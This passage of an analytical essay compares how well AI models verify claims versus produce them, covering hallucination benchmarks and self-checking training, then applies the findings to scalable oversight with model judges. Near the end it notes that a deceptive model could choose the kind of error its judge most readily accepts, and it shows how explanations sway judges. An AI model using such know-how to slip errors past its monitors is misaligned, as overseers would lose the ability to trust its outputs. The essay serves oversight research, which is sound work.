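Longer descriptions explain part of the result. If false mentions occur independently, the rise in faulty descriptions implies about 2.6 times as many false objects per description. The share of mentions that were false rose by only a fifth, so the retrained model would have named roughly twice as many objects. The higher error rate could therefore come from a lower threshold for naming objects, and the decline on POPE from a shift in the threshold for answering "yes".

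In a control experiment, training LLaVA on 10,000 of its own captions left its error rates almost unchanged, at 7.5 per cent false mentions and 30.6 per cent faulty descriptions. The damage therefore came from the content of the stronger model's captions, not from the additional training.

### Training on a model's own checks

The same team's main method, OSCAR, rewards a model for sentences that pass the model's own check. A search program generates alternative sentences and continues the caption from the promising ones. Each complete caption also gets a quality score, but only if every object in it appears in COCO's labels. The researchers then trained the model to prefer high-scoring text to low-scoring text, in three rounds of 120,000 pairs each.

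| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | After | LLaVA-1.5-13B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S, COCO | 49.0% | 27.6% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| CHAIR, AMBER | 7.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Coverage, AMBER | 49.6% | 45.7% | 50.9% | 47.6% |
| POPE F1 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| Yes/no accuracy, AMBER | 72.2% | 75.8% | 67.9% | 72.4% |

The descriptions became much more faithful, while POPE scores hardly changed. Coverage fell by three to four points, so some of the improvement came from saying less. A rough estimate from signal detection theory is that a stricter threshold that reduced the smaller model's coverage this much would have removed about a quarter of its false mentions on AMBER. The number per image actually fell by nearly half, and by more than 60 per cent for the larger model. Both models therefore seem to have become better at choosing what to mention.

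The yes/no scores on AMBER did improve, by about four points. Chen and colleagues do not give separate rates for true and false claims, so these gains could come from answering "no" more often, which is always correct on AMBER's questions about whether an object is present.

Self-checking also did little on its own. After one round of training with the search and the model's checks but without the labels, CHAIR_S fell from 49.0 to 45.6 per cent. It fell to 44.0 with the search and the labels but without the checks, and to 32.0 with everything together. POPE F1 stayed between 86.0 and 86.1 in all three cases. The model's checks helped mainly when combined with human-made labels, the same ones CHAIR uses for scoring. The results on AMBER are more convincing because its images come from elsewhere.

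POVID, an earlier training method in the same comparison, lowered false mentions on AMBER from 7.6 to 5.0 per cent without reducing coverage. Yes/no accuracy on the same benchmark went from 72.2 to 71.9 per cent, so a model's descriptions can evidently become more faithful without its yes/no answers becoming more accurate.

### Reducing the tendency to say yes

The reverse experiment would change a model's yes/no answers and then look at its captions. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports the first half of this experiment. The researchers changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention while it was running, without retraining it. Such models put much of their attention on the tokens before the image, which hold a standard system message and carry little information. In the last eight of the model's 32 layers, the researchers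 divided all of this attention between the image and the question.

Accuracy improved on six of the seven yes/no tests they used. The published accuracy and share of yes answers are enough to calculate *d′* and *c* before and after the change:

| Test | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 83.7% → 88.4% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → 0.28 |
| POPE | 86.9% → 87.2% | 2.27 → 2.40 | −0.15 → 0.33 |
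| HallusionBench | 45.6% → 53.3% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| SugarCrepe | 57.5% → 62.8% | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
| NaturalBench | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
| Winoground | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| MME | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 | 0.28 → 0.75 |

The intervention made the model stricter on every test, raising its criterion by between 0.4 and 1.1. Its sensitivity, or ability to tell true claims from false ones, rose slightly on three tests and fell on four. On Winoground, which asks whether a caption matches an image when another caption has the same words in a different order, accuracy improved even though sensitivity fell.

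Chan and colleagues explain the exception, MME, differently. They propose that attention to the system message encourages coarse representations of the image, which are good enough for MME's questions about landmarks and film posters but not for finer distinctions. In support, they found that the model's representations of image and text became less similar after the change. But the accuracy scores can be explained without this proposal, because the model already said yes too rarely on MME and a stricter threshold could only lower its accuracy. POPE shows a similar pattern. With random lures, the criterion was already near zero, and accuracy fell from 90.4 to 88.7 per cent. With adversarial lures, the model had been too ready to say yes, and accuracy rose from 82.2 to 85.1 per cent. Sensitivity increased a little in both cases.

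The study covered only yes/no answers and did not measure captions. Two smaller tests suggest that captions would change little. In one, which used questions with the options A and B, accuracy rose only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. In the other, the model had to say whether strange pictures showed a normal scene and give an explanation. For a picture of strawberries on a pizza, the intervention changed the answer from yes to no, but the explanation had already called the pizza unusual. The effect may also be specific to this model, since the same change raised accuracy by no more than half a per cent in Qwen2-VL-7B and gave no consistent benefit in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B.

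### Teaching language models invented facts

Researchers cannot easily control what a vision-language model was trained on, but with text they can invent a fact, decide how often a model trains on it and test the model after every pass. Davidson and colleagues did this with 150 invented facts about politics, medicine, religion, science and society. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them. They used two models from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

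The training data contained only statements. The researchers tested the model by asking it to produce an answer ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") or to judge a proposed one. They asked about each proposed answer twice, once whether it was correct and once whether it was incorrect, to cancel out any preference for answering yes.

In the first of the experiment's three phases, the models learned the facts. Verification improved before generation in all eight models, and for a time they could judge answers well above chance but produce almost none of them. With more training, generation caught up, except in the smallest Phi-4 model, where a gap remained to the end. The training loss, which developers usually watch, fell steadily throughout and did not reveal the gap.

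In the second phase, training continued on about 1,000 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The models soon could no longer produce the invented facts. Their verification scores fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models and in those that had been trained longer on the facts beforehand.

In the third phase, the researchers took models that had learned the facts and trained them further on the same sentences with a new answer in each. The models soon produced the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the training data included no statement that the old answer was now wrong. Accepting both is not always a contradiction, because some of the facts allow two answers, as when a disease has more than one cure.

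The design of the false claims weakens the first result. The researchers paired an invented answer with a real question, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, because a question about two imaginary things might have no definite answer. But a model can reject this claim from what it already knows about malaria. Accuracy on the false claims stayed close to its starting level during training, so the early gain in verification came from accepting the true ones. A model could accept a true claim because it recognized the two names as a pair, or just because it recognized each name. A harder test would pair one invented cure with the disease that another invented cure treats.

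Davidson and colleagues' results do not require verification and generation to be distinct capabilities, although they conclude that researchers should treat them that way. MacDougall's theory of human memory, in which recall needs a stronger trace than recognition, predicts the first two phases. As a fact grows stronger, the model can verify it before it can generate it, and as the fact fades, the model loses the ability to generate it first. The third phase also fits if each answer has its own strength, because a model that has to produce one answer gives the strongest, while a model that judges answers one at a time can accept every answer above the threshold for verification.

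### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not control the training of commercial models, so they used facts that the web covers to different degrees. They asked about three kinds of fact from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, which many sources report; final scores of NBA basketball games, which fewer sources report; and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery, which hardly anyone discusses after the draw. To make false claims, they changed the index by up to 2 per cent, the scores by up to 10 points, or two of the lottery numbers.

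The models could neither produce nor verify facts about old and little-reported events. They could verify facts about better-covered events but often couldn't produce them, and they could do both for the best-covered events. This is the same order as in the training experiment. The change came earliest for the stock index, and the models never reached the stage of doing both for lottery numbers. This table averages over the three kinds of fact, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The last column is a new calculation.

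| Model | Produces the fact | Accepts true claims | Rejects false claims | Verification accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |

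All six models appear to be much better at verifying than at producing facts, but the two scores have different baselines. A person who knows nothing about a basketball game will almost never guess the score, yet will judge half of the claims about it correctly. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the facts, uses that knowledge in both tests and guesses otherwise. Its verification accuracy should then be

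$$k+\tfrac12(1-k)$$

If *k* is the share of facts a model produces, this calculation comes within two points of the measured accuracy for five of the six models. A bias towards yes would not affect the calculation, because it would raise accuracy on true claims as much as it lowered accuracy on false ones. The average gap is therefore about what we would expect if a model used a single store of facts for both tasks and guessed when it didn't know.

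However, averages can obscure a real gap between production and verification in the middle range. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80 per cent of true scores and rejected 88 per cent of false ones. Its verification accuracy was therefore 84 per cent, above the 75 per cent expected if it knew half the scores and guessed on the rest. Guessing also cannot explain the results on invented facts, because some models verified those facts well above chance while producing almost none of them.

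Refusals also affect the comparison. Some models declined to state facts they were unsure of, which counts as a failure to produce them, but no model declined to judge a claim. Such refusals partly explain GPT 5.4 nano's score of zero.

The six models rank in the same order on verification and generation, but they differ so much in size that almost any test of knowledge would rank them this way. More reasoning changed verification but barely changed generation. When GPT 5.4 mini reasoned for longer, it accepted more true claims (91 per cent, up from 71) but rejected fewer false ones (43 per cent, down from 54). The share of facts it could produce rose only from 30 to 31 per cent.

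The researchers looked for the "multi-verse" state in these models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking with one song at each rank. They asked the models whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week. The models were less likely to reject a song if it had held that rank a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten, and the difference shrank for songs that had held the rank in more distant weeks. An outdated answer is therefore a harder lure than a random one, like POPE's adversarial lures. But the models could also have confused the dates, which would produce the same pattern without any trace of an earlier belief.

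### Training a model to check its answers

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained language models to check themselves before committing to an answer. Each training example in their method, VeriFY, starts with the model's answer to a trivia question. A larger model then writes a related question, such as a rephrasing of the first, and the model being trained answers it separately. After reading that exchange, it answers the first question again. If its two answers to the first question disagree, the example ends with a refusal to answer. Many of these examples contain false statements, so one version of the method trained only on the text after the last false statement.

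Gemma-2-9B originally answered 77.0 per cent of the test questions correctly and 22.0 per cent wrongly. After this training, it answered 74.7 per cent correctly and 10.0 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. It declined about 6 per cent of the questions it had previously got right and 47 per cent of the others. Its correct answers and its refusals of questions it had previously got right together come to 79.2 per cent of the test, close to the original 77.0 per cent, so at most a few per cent of the questions went from wrong to right. The improvement therefore comes mostly from declining questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

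Gemma-2-9B got most of this benefit without training. When the untrained model produced several answers and declined if they disagreed, it gave 74.0 per cent correct and 11.3 per cent wrong answers. Training mattered more for small models. With the same sampling method, Qwen2.5-3B declined so often that its correct answers fell from 55.5 to 14.8 per cent. After VeriFY training, it still gave 52.2 per cent correct answers, and its wrong answers fell from 40.5 to 19.1 per cent.

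The learned check also depends on which model's uncertainty the training examples reflect. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on examples from Qwen2.5-7B, it declined only 1.5 per cent of questions. Examples from the smaller Qwen model worked much better for the larger Qwen model. The main results cover only final answers, so they do not show whether the trained models also became better at judging claims proposed by someone else. Self-checking could have improved because the models judge more accurately or because they now act on judgements they could already make.

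### Which changes carry over

Giving a model more usable information seems to improve both verification and the faithfulness of its outputs, but at different rates. After reading a fact enough times, language models could both verify and produce it, and lists of objects improved both of LLaVA-v1.3's scores. Changing the threshold for saying yes affected yes/no scores but barely changed descriptions, where these were measured. Training that rewarded faithful text improved descriptions but had little effect on POPE scores. This last result is consistent with verification being the stronger ability, since descriptions could improve before reaching its level. It is also consistent with the two abilities being separate, or with a single ability that POPE measures too coarsely.

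None of these studies ran the most informative experiment, which would train a vision-language model only on yes/no questions, show that its *d′* had risen, and then measure its captions. The questions would need to cover only some kinds of object. If captions improved only for those objects, better recognition would be a likely cause. If they improved equally for all objects, a general change in style or caution would be more likely.

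A second group of models should receive the same images and the same amount of training on a different task, as in the test where LLaVA learned from its own captions. Researchers would also have to compare captions at equal coverage. They would need to repeat the training several times, because a half-point difference on POPE after a single run could easily be due to chance. The labels used to score the captions should not be used in training. Otherwise a model can learn the annotators' habits, and its captions will look more faithful than they are.

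## What this means for having models check models

Developers already use models to judge answers, code and research that people have no time to read, and they train other models on those verdicts. Many of these schemes assume that checking work takes less ability than producing it. If that is true, a judge could supervise a model as capable as itself, or more capable. Asking a model whether a photograph shows a clock is a very simple case of such checking.

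### The case that checking is easier

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the argument in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). If a person and an AI system are about equally capable at a task, and judging the work is easier than doing it, the person has an advantage as the judge. A second AI system can add to that advantage by pointing out flaws. Training on the person's verdicts then makes the first system better at the task, so it can help people judge harder tasks, and the cycle repeats. Leike expects this to work long enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, but not forever. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he said a common theme of scalable oversight is that evaluation should be easier than generation.

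Leike draws his evidence from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare smartphones that they could never build. The evidence from research is less clear. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of decisions, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

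The "verifier's law" in Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, since a quick and reliable check lets a developer reward a model many thousands of times. People can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. An answer key lets them check a maths answer in seconds, and a good set of tests lets them check a program just as quickly. COCO's labels likewise make captions easier to check.

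### Where checking is harder

Neither Wei nor Leike thinks checking is always easier than producing the work. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli but testing it would take years. Leike points out, among other examples, that it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. He also expects deliberately hidden flaws to be much harder to find than accidental ones.

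Computability theory gives a more extreme example of checking being harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. The P ≠ NP conjecture doesn't apply here, because it concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check.

A defender of easy checking can reply that a supervisor doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the supervisor can ask for a simpler one. This works with a cooperative author, but a hostile one could write a program that looks simple and contains a trick. A second model could then look for the trick. It is hard to confirm that a long program has no security flaw, but much easier to confirm a flaw in a particular line after someone has pointed to it.

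To call a caption faithful, a judge has to find every claim in it and check each one. A POPE question such as "Is there a clock in the image?" supplies the claim, so POPE tests only the checking, which is the easier half of the job. An oversight scheme that relies on this skill also needs a reliable way to pick out the doubtful claims.

Whether models can reliably check other models also depends on how easy checking is in absolute terms. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the view that verifying solutions is generally "easy". Wentworth does not share this view, but writes that it would make delegation "fundamentally viable" if true. It would not be enough for checking to be easier than producing. A judge could have an easier task than the model it checks and still miss 40 per cent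 of that model's errors.

### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generation–verification gap. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. A computational gap occurs when finding a solution takes a long search but checking it does not, as with a sudoku. An aesthetic gap is a matter of taste. People can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him, and language models can prefer a stronger model's text to their own without being able to match it.

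Answering questions about objects in images is most like checking facts, because the claims are short, the answers are yes or no, and annotators can settle most cases. Deciding whether an image contains a clock doesn't require a long search or much taste, so POPE scores are at best indirect evidence of how well a model can check a proof or judge an essay.

Davidson and colleagues also define the gap for a model that checks its own answers. Let *p* be the share of its answers that are correct, *H* the share of correct answers it accepts, and *F* the share of wrong answers it accepts. In this notation, the accuracy of its self-verification and the gap are

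$$U_{SV}=pH+(1-p)(1-F),\qquad \Delta=U_{SV}-p$$

Rearranging the terms gives

$$\Delta=(1-p)(1-F)-p\,(1-H)$$

The gap is therefore the share of outputs that are errors the model catches, minus the share that are correct answers it wrongly rejects.

The gap between a model's accuracy at checking its answers and its accuracy at answering can mislead in both directions. A model that answers 20 per cent of questions correctly and then rejects all its answers has a checking accuracy of 80 per cent and a gap of 0.6, although it cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. Another model might answer 90 per cent of questions correctly (*p* = 0.9), accept 90 per cent of its correct answers (*H* = 0.9) and accept 20 per cent of its wrong ones (*F* = 0.2). It catches four fifths of its errors, but its gap is slightly negative (−0.01) because it also rejects a tenth of its correct answers, which are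 far more numerous.

For answers that users propose, Davidson and colleagues subtract the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. This removes the undeserved credit in the first example, but the useful checker in the second still scores just below zero, because accepting everything would be right 90 per cent of the time.

### What passes the check

Someone who will use only the accepted outputs needs to know how many of them are correct:

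$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}$$

The same relation is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of correct outputs to wrong ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds by *H*/*F*:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{H}{F}$$

The table shows a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and four judges that accept 90 per cent of its correct outputs.

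| Wrong outputs accepted (*F*) | Correct among accepted | Errors accepted per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 5 |
| 20% | 97.6% | 20 |
| 60% | 93.1% | 60 |
| 90% | 90.0% | 90 |

The last judge adds nothing, because it accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones. The two middle values of *F* are close to measured rates for LLaVA-1.5, which confirms about 20 per cent of absent objects on POPE but, by one count, 61 per cent of the objects it has itself hallucinated. A developer who relied on the POPE figure would underestimate the number of errors that get through by a factor of about three.

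*F* also depends on which errors the supervised model makes, so it can rise without any change in the judge. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Eighty are obvious, and the judge accepts 10 per cent of them, or 8. The other 20 are subtle, and it accepts 60 per cent of those, or 12. *F* is therefore 20 per cent. If further training removes all the obvious errors, *F* rises to 60 per cent.

The new model is much better, with 98 per cent of its outputs correct, but the judge now contributes very little. If the judge still accepts 90 per cent of correct outputs, filtering raises the share that are correct only from 98.0 to 98.7 per cent. The same thing could happen when developers train a model directly on a judge's verdicts, because the training discourages errors that the judge detects and rewards those it misses.

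### Stronger models make less obvious errors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how error detection changes with the strength of the model that made the errors. They used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each model then judged samples of answers from all 15 models. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

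Most judges accepted correct answers at a high rate whichever model had written them, but they rejected fewer wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from a separate set of harder problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

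The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. A stronger model might overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from there, so a judge has much less to notice.

These rates greatly affect how informative a verdict is. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95 per cent of correct answers from either model. Its acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 3 for Llama-3.1-8B (0.95/0.32), but by only 1.14 for Qwen3-32B (0.95/0.83). If 90 per cent of Qwen3-32B's answers are correct, about 91 per cent of its accepted answers are.

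Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit of checking as the share of correct answers among those the judge accepts, minus the share among all answers. The benefit was largest for answers from fairly weak models. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B before checking. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. This helps people who want to save money by using a small model and can afford a strong judge. The benefit was smallest when the judge was no stronger than the model it checked, which is the arrangement scalable oversight needs.

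A better judge helps in some cases. Across the 15 models, those that solved more problems also judged more accurately, and the correlation was above 0.9 for problems of medium difficulty. However, the models differ greatly in ability, so a strong correlation is unsurprising, as with the nine models on AMBER. On hard maths problems, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of *H* and 1 − *F*) levelled off at around 65 per cent however good the judge was, and on hard reasoning problems it was below chance. On the hardest problems, the easiest problems and the strongest models' answers, GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B were about equally useful as judges, and neither added much.

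Part of the reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, 39.1 per cent of their wrong rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. Checking this way is no easier than producing an answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current judges probably do better on the same problems, but current models also make fewer obvious errors.

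### How explanations affect a judge

A model's explanation of its answer can change a judge's verdict even when the answer and the evidence stay the same. Two studies from 2026 measured this effect using signal detection theory and found shifts in opposite directions.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers about images. They chose 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 of these correctly and 96 wrongly. The judges saw each image, question and answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer.

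Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 per cent of the wrong answers on average. This fell to 29.7 per cent when they saw a plain justification and 28.6 per cent when they saw the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written along with its answer. Rejections of correct answers also fell, from 23.3 per cent to 12.6 with the justification and 11.7 with the reasoning. The criterion *c*, which is lower when a judge accepts more readily, fell by 0.39 with the justification and 0.45 with the reasoning, while *d′* showed no clear change.

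Most of this effect does not show in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points, from 58.3 per cent, because the judges gained nearly as much on correct answers as they lost on wrong ones. If 90 per cent of a model's answers were correct, the average rates imply that a plain justification would lower the share of correct answers among the accepted ones from 92.3 to 91.8 per cent, a difference that someone reading only those answers would hardly notice. But the judges would accept 70 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 58, so a safety team would have a fifth more missed errors.

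Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and dense information, and on average these reduced the judges' rejections of wrong answers about as much as a plain justification did (12.5 points against 12.7). The effect depended on whether the text supported the particular answer. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter, raising *c* by 0.95. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

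In the other study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models audited restaurant recommendations. In each of 19 tasks, a user wanted a restaurant that met several conditions, such as low prices, good food and good service. The auditing model saw the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either met every condition or broke exactly one. When it broke one, one of the excerpts revealed the problem.

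The researchers varied how much the assistant claimed to have checked. Some versions included no account of its work, while others included a four-step summary or a detailed walk-through of every condition. In the most elaborate version, the assistant also claimed to have re-examined one particular condition. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the condition that the recommendation violated.

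The auditors caught nearly every wrong recommendation in all versions. But when the review excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, the auditors rejected 39 per cent of correct recommendations when there was no account and 60 per cent when there was the most elaborate one. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the figure rose from 58 to 96 per cent. For the two Claude Opus models, it changed by only 8 and 11 points.

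In this study, "yes" means rejection, so its *c* has the opposite sign. The table puts both studies on the same scale, with "yes" as acceptance.

| | Images, plain justification added | Restaurants, most elaborate account added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 77% → 87% | 61% → 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 58% → 70% | 1% → 0% |
| Change in *c* | −0.39 | +0.64 |

*Beyond Accuracy* concludes that the auditors' sensitivity stayed about the same, but its data can't establish this. The pooled *d′* of 2.68 for the most elaborate account is based on about 285 judgements of wrong recommendations, none of which were misses. Two misses would have lowered it to about 2.1. The increase in wrongly rejected recommendations is much better established.

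Differences in design could explain why the shifts went in opposite directions. The restaurant auditors had clear written evidence of every error, and their instructions warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong. The image judges had to interpret medical scans and charts, and they accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. A plausible explanation may have more influence when the image is hard to interpret. The image explanations also gave reasons for the answer, while the restaurant accounts mostly asserted that someone had checked. Those assertions gave the auditor more claims to confirm.

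In about 60 per cent of the cases where an auditor wrongly rejected a correct recommendation, its stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. The auditors stopped giving this reason when the researchers added the restaurant's name to each excerpt, and wrong rejections became much less common. Three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations as the account grew longer. No experiment has varied both the clarity of the evidence and the kind of explanation, so we can only guess why the results were opposite. A developer can't assume that explanations will make judges either more lenient or stricter.

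### Judging research proposals

Leike's plan depends on judging alignment research, for which there is often no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers felt confident. The model must pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred, so a general tendency to approve proposals cannot raise or lower its score.

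Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 per cent, and most other models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the benchmark's preferences 77 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can hardly rank the models. It does suggest that models have improved less on this task than on others. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made a serious attempt, since the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little written reasoning and could not search the web. The benchmark also counts as correct whatever a few researchers preferred,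 and they may have been wrong about which experiments would succeed.

Larger tests would reduce the statistical uncertainty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and used reviewers' soundness scores as labels. A score near 60 per cent on that many separate items would have a margin of error of about 3 points instead of 10, though the labels would still be people's opinions.

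Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, reported a similar difficulty in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). His team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, and made little progress. He is still optimistic, partly because many areas of alignment research have measurable results. Anthropic has since had AI agents look for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. Safety benchmarks measured how well each method worked, so no model had to judge in advance which ideas were good. The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers.

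### What carries over from tests with objects

Questions about objects, like those in POPE, are unusually easy to judge. Each question names the claim to check, the image is still available, and the judge can consider one object at a time. A model that does well under these conditions may do much worse when it has to find the doubtful claim in a long argument, so a high POPE score is poor evidence that a model can supervise other models.

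A model's failures in checking its own outputs are more likely to carry over to checking other models. A model has trouble rejecting claims it made up, and a model acting as a judge misses many of a stronger model's errors. In both settings, how readily it accepts a claim also varies with the wording and the accompanying text.

Yes/no questions about a caption's own claims cannot detect omissions. A judge could confirm the caption "a woman" without learning that the picture also shows a man with a knife. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found a similar weakness in judges of maths solutions. When a solution lacked a required step, four language models still passed it between 78 and 99 per cent of the time. The largest, Gemma-4-26B, objected to 29.3 per cent of solutions with an invented fact but to only 4.7 per cent of those with a missing step. Madiraju accepts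 that some of these passes were defensible, because the judges had to say whether the answer followed and a reader can sometimes fill in a missing step. An overseer who needs to know whether a report leaves out a failed safety test would have to ask about that separately.

Deliberate deception is even further from what object tests measure. LLaVA-1.5 invented its clock by accident, whereas a deceptive model could choose the kind of error that its judge is most likely to accept. If a judge accepts 5 per cent of most kinds of error but 90 per cent of one rare kind, its average *F* on accidental errors might be 6 per cent, but its *F* against a model that makes only the rare kind would be 90 per cent.

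### What an oversight scheme should report

A single accuracy figure is not enough to evaluate a judge. Its developers should report *H* and *F* separately, measured on outputs of the model it will supervise and at the threshold they will use. They should also report the share of that model's outputs that are correct before checking, since the same judge can be very useful for one model and almost useless for another. Because *F* can rise as the supervised model improves, they need to measure *F* again after each round of training.

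*F* is hard to measure when errors are rare. If 98 per cent of a model's outputs are correct, 1,000 outputs contain only about 20 errors. A judge that accepts four of them has a measured *F* of 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 44 per cent. Researchers can plant errors to get a larger sample, but planted errors may be easier to spot. Without explanations, the judges in the study by Cai and colleagues rejected 84 per cent of deliberately wrong answers and only 42 per cent of GPT-5.4 mini's own mistakes. The deliberate errors were on easier questions, which accounts for some of the difference.

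Developers should also publish an ROC curve or its AUC, which shows whether a different threshold would help. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Beyond Accuracy* gives an example with 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. Without an account of the assistant's work, the auditors miss 7 errors and reject 195 correct recommendations. With a detailed account, they miss no errors but reject 300 correct recommendations. The detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. The test should present outputs in the same form as in real use, with any explanations attached, and include some outputs with important omissions.

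Evaluations of schemes that use several judges need to include how often the judges make the same mistakes. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and a judge has *H* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.6, 93.1 per cent of the outputs the judge accepts are correct. Requiring a second judge with the same rates to accept as well would raise this to 95.3 per cent if the judges' errors were independent, but would add nothing if the two always agreed. In a comment on *Alignment is not solved*, a reader raises this concern about automated research in general. Human scientists correct one another partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, may all miss the same flaw.
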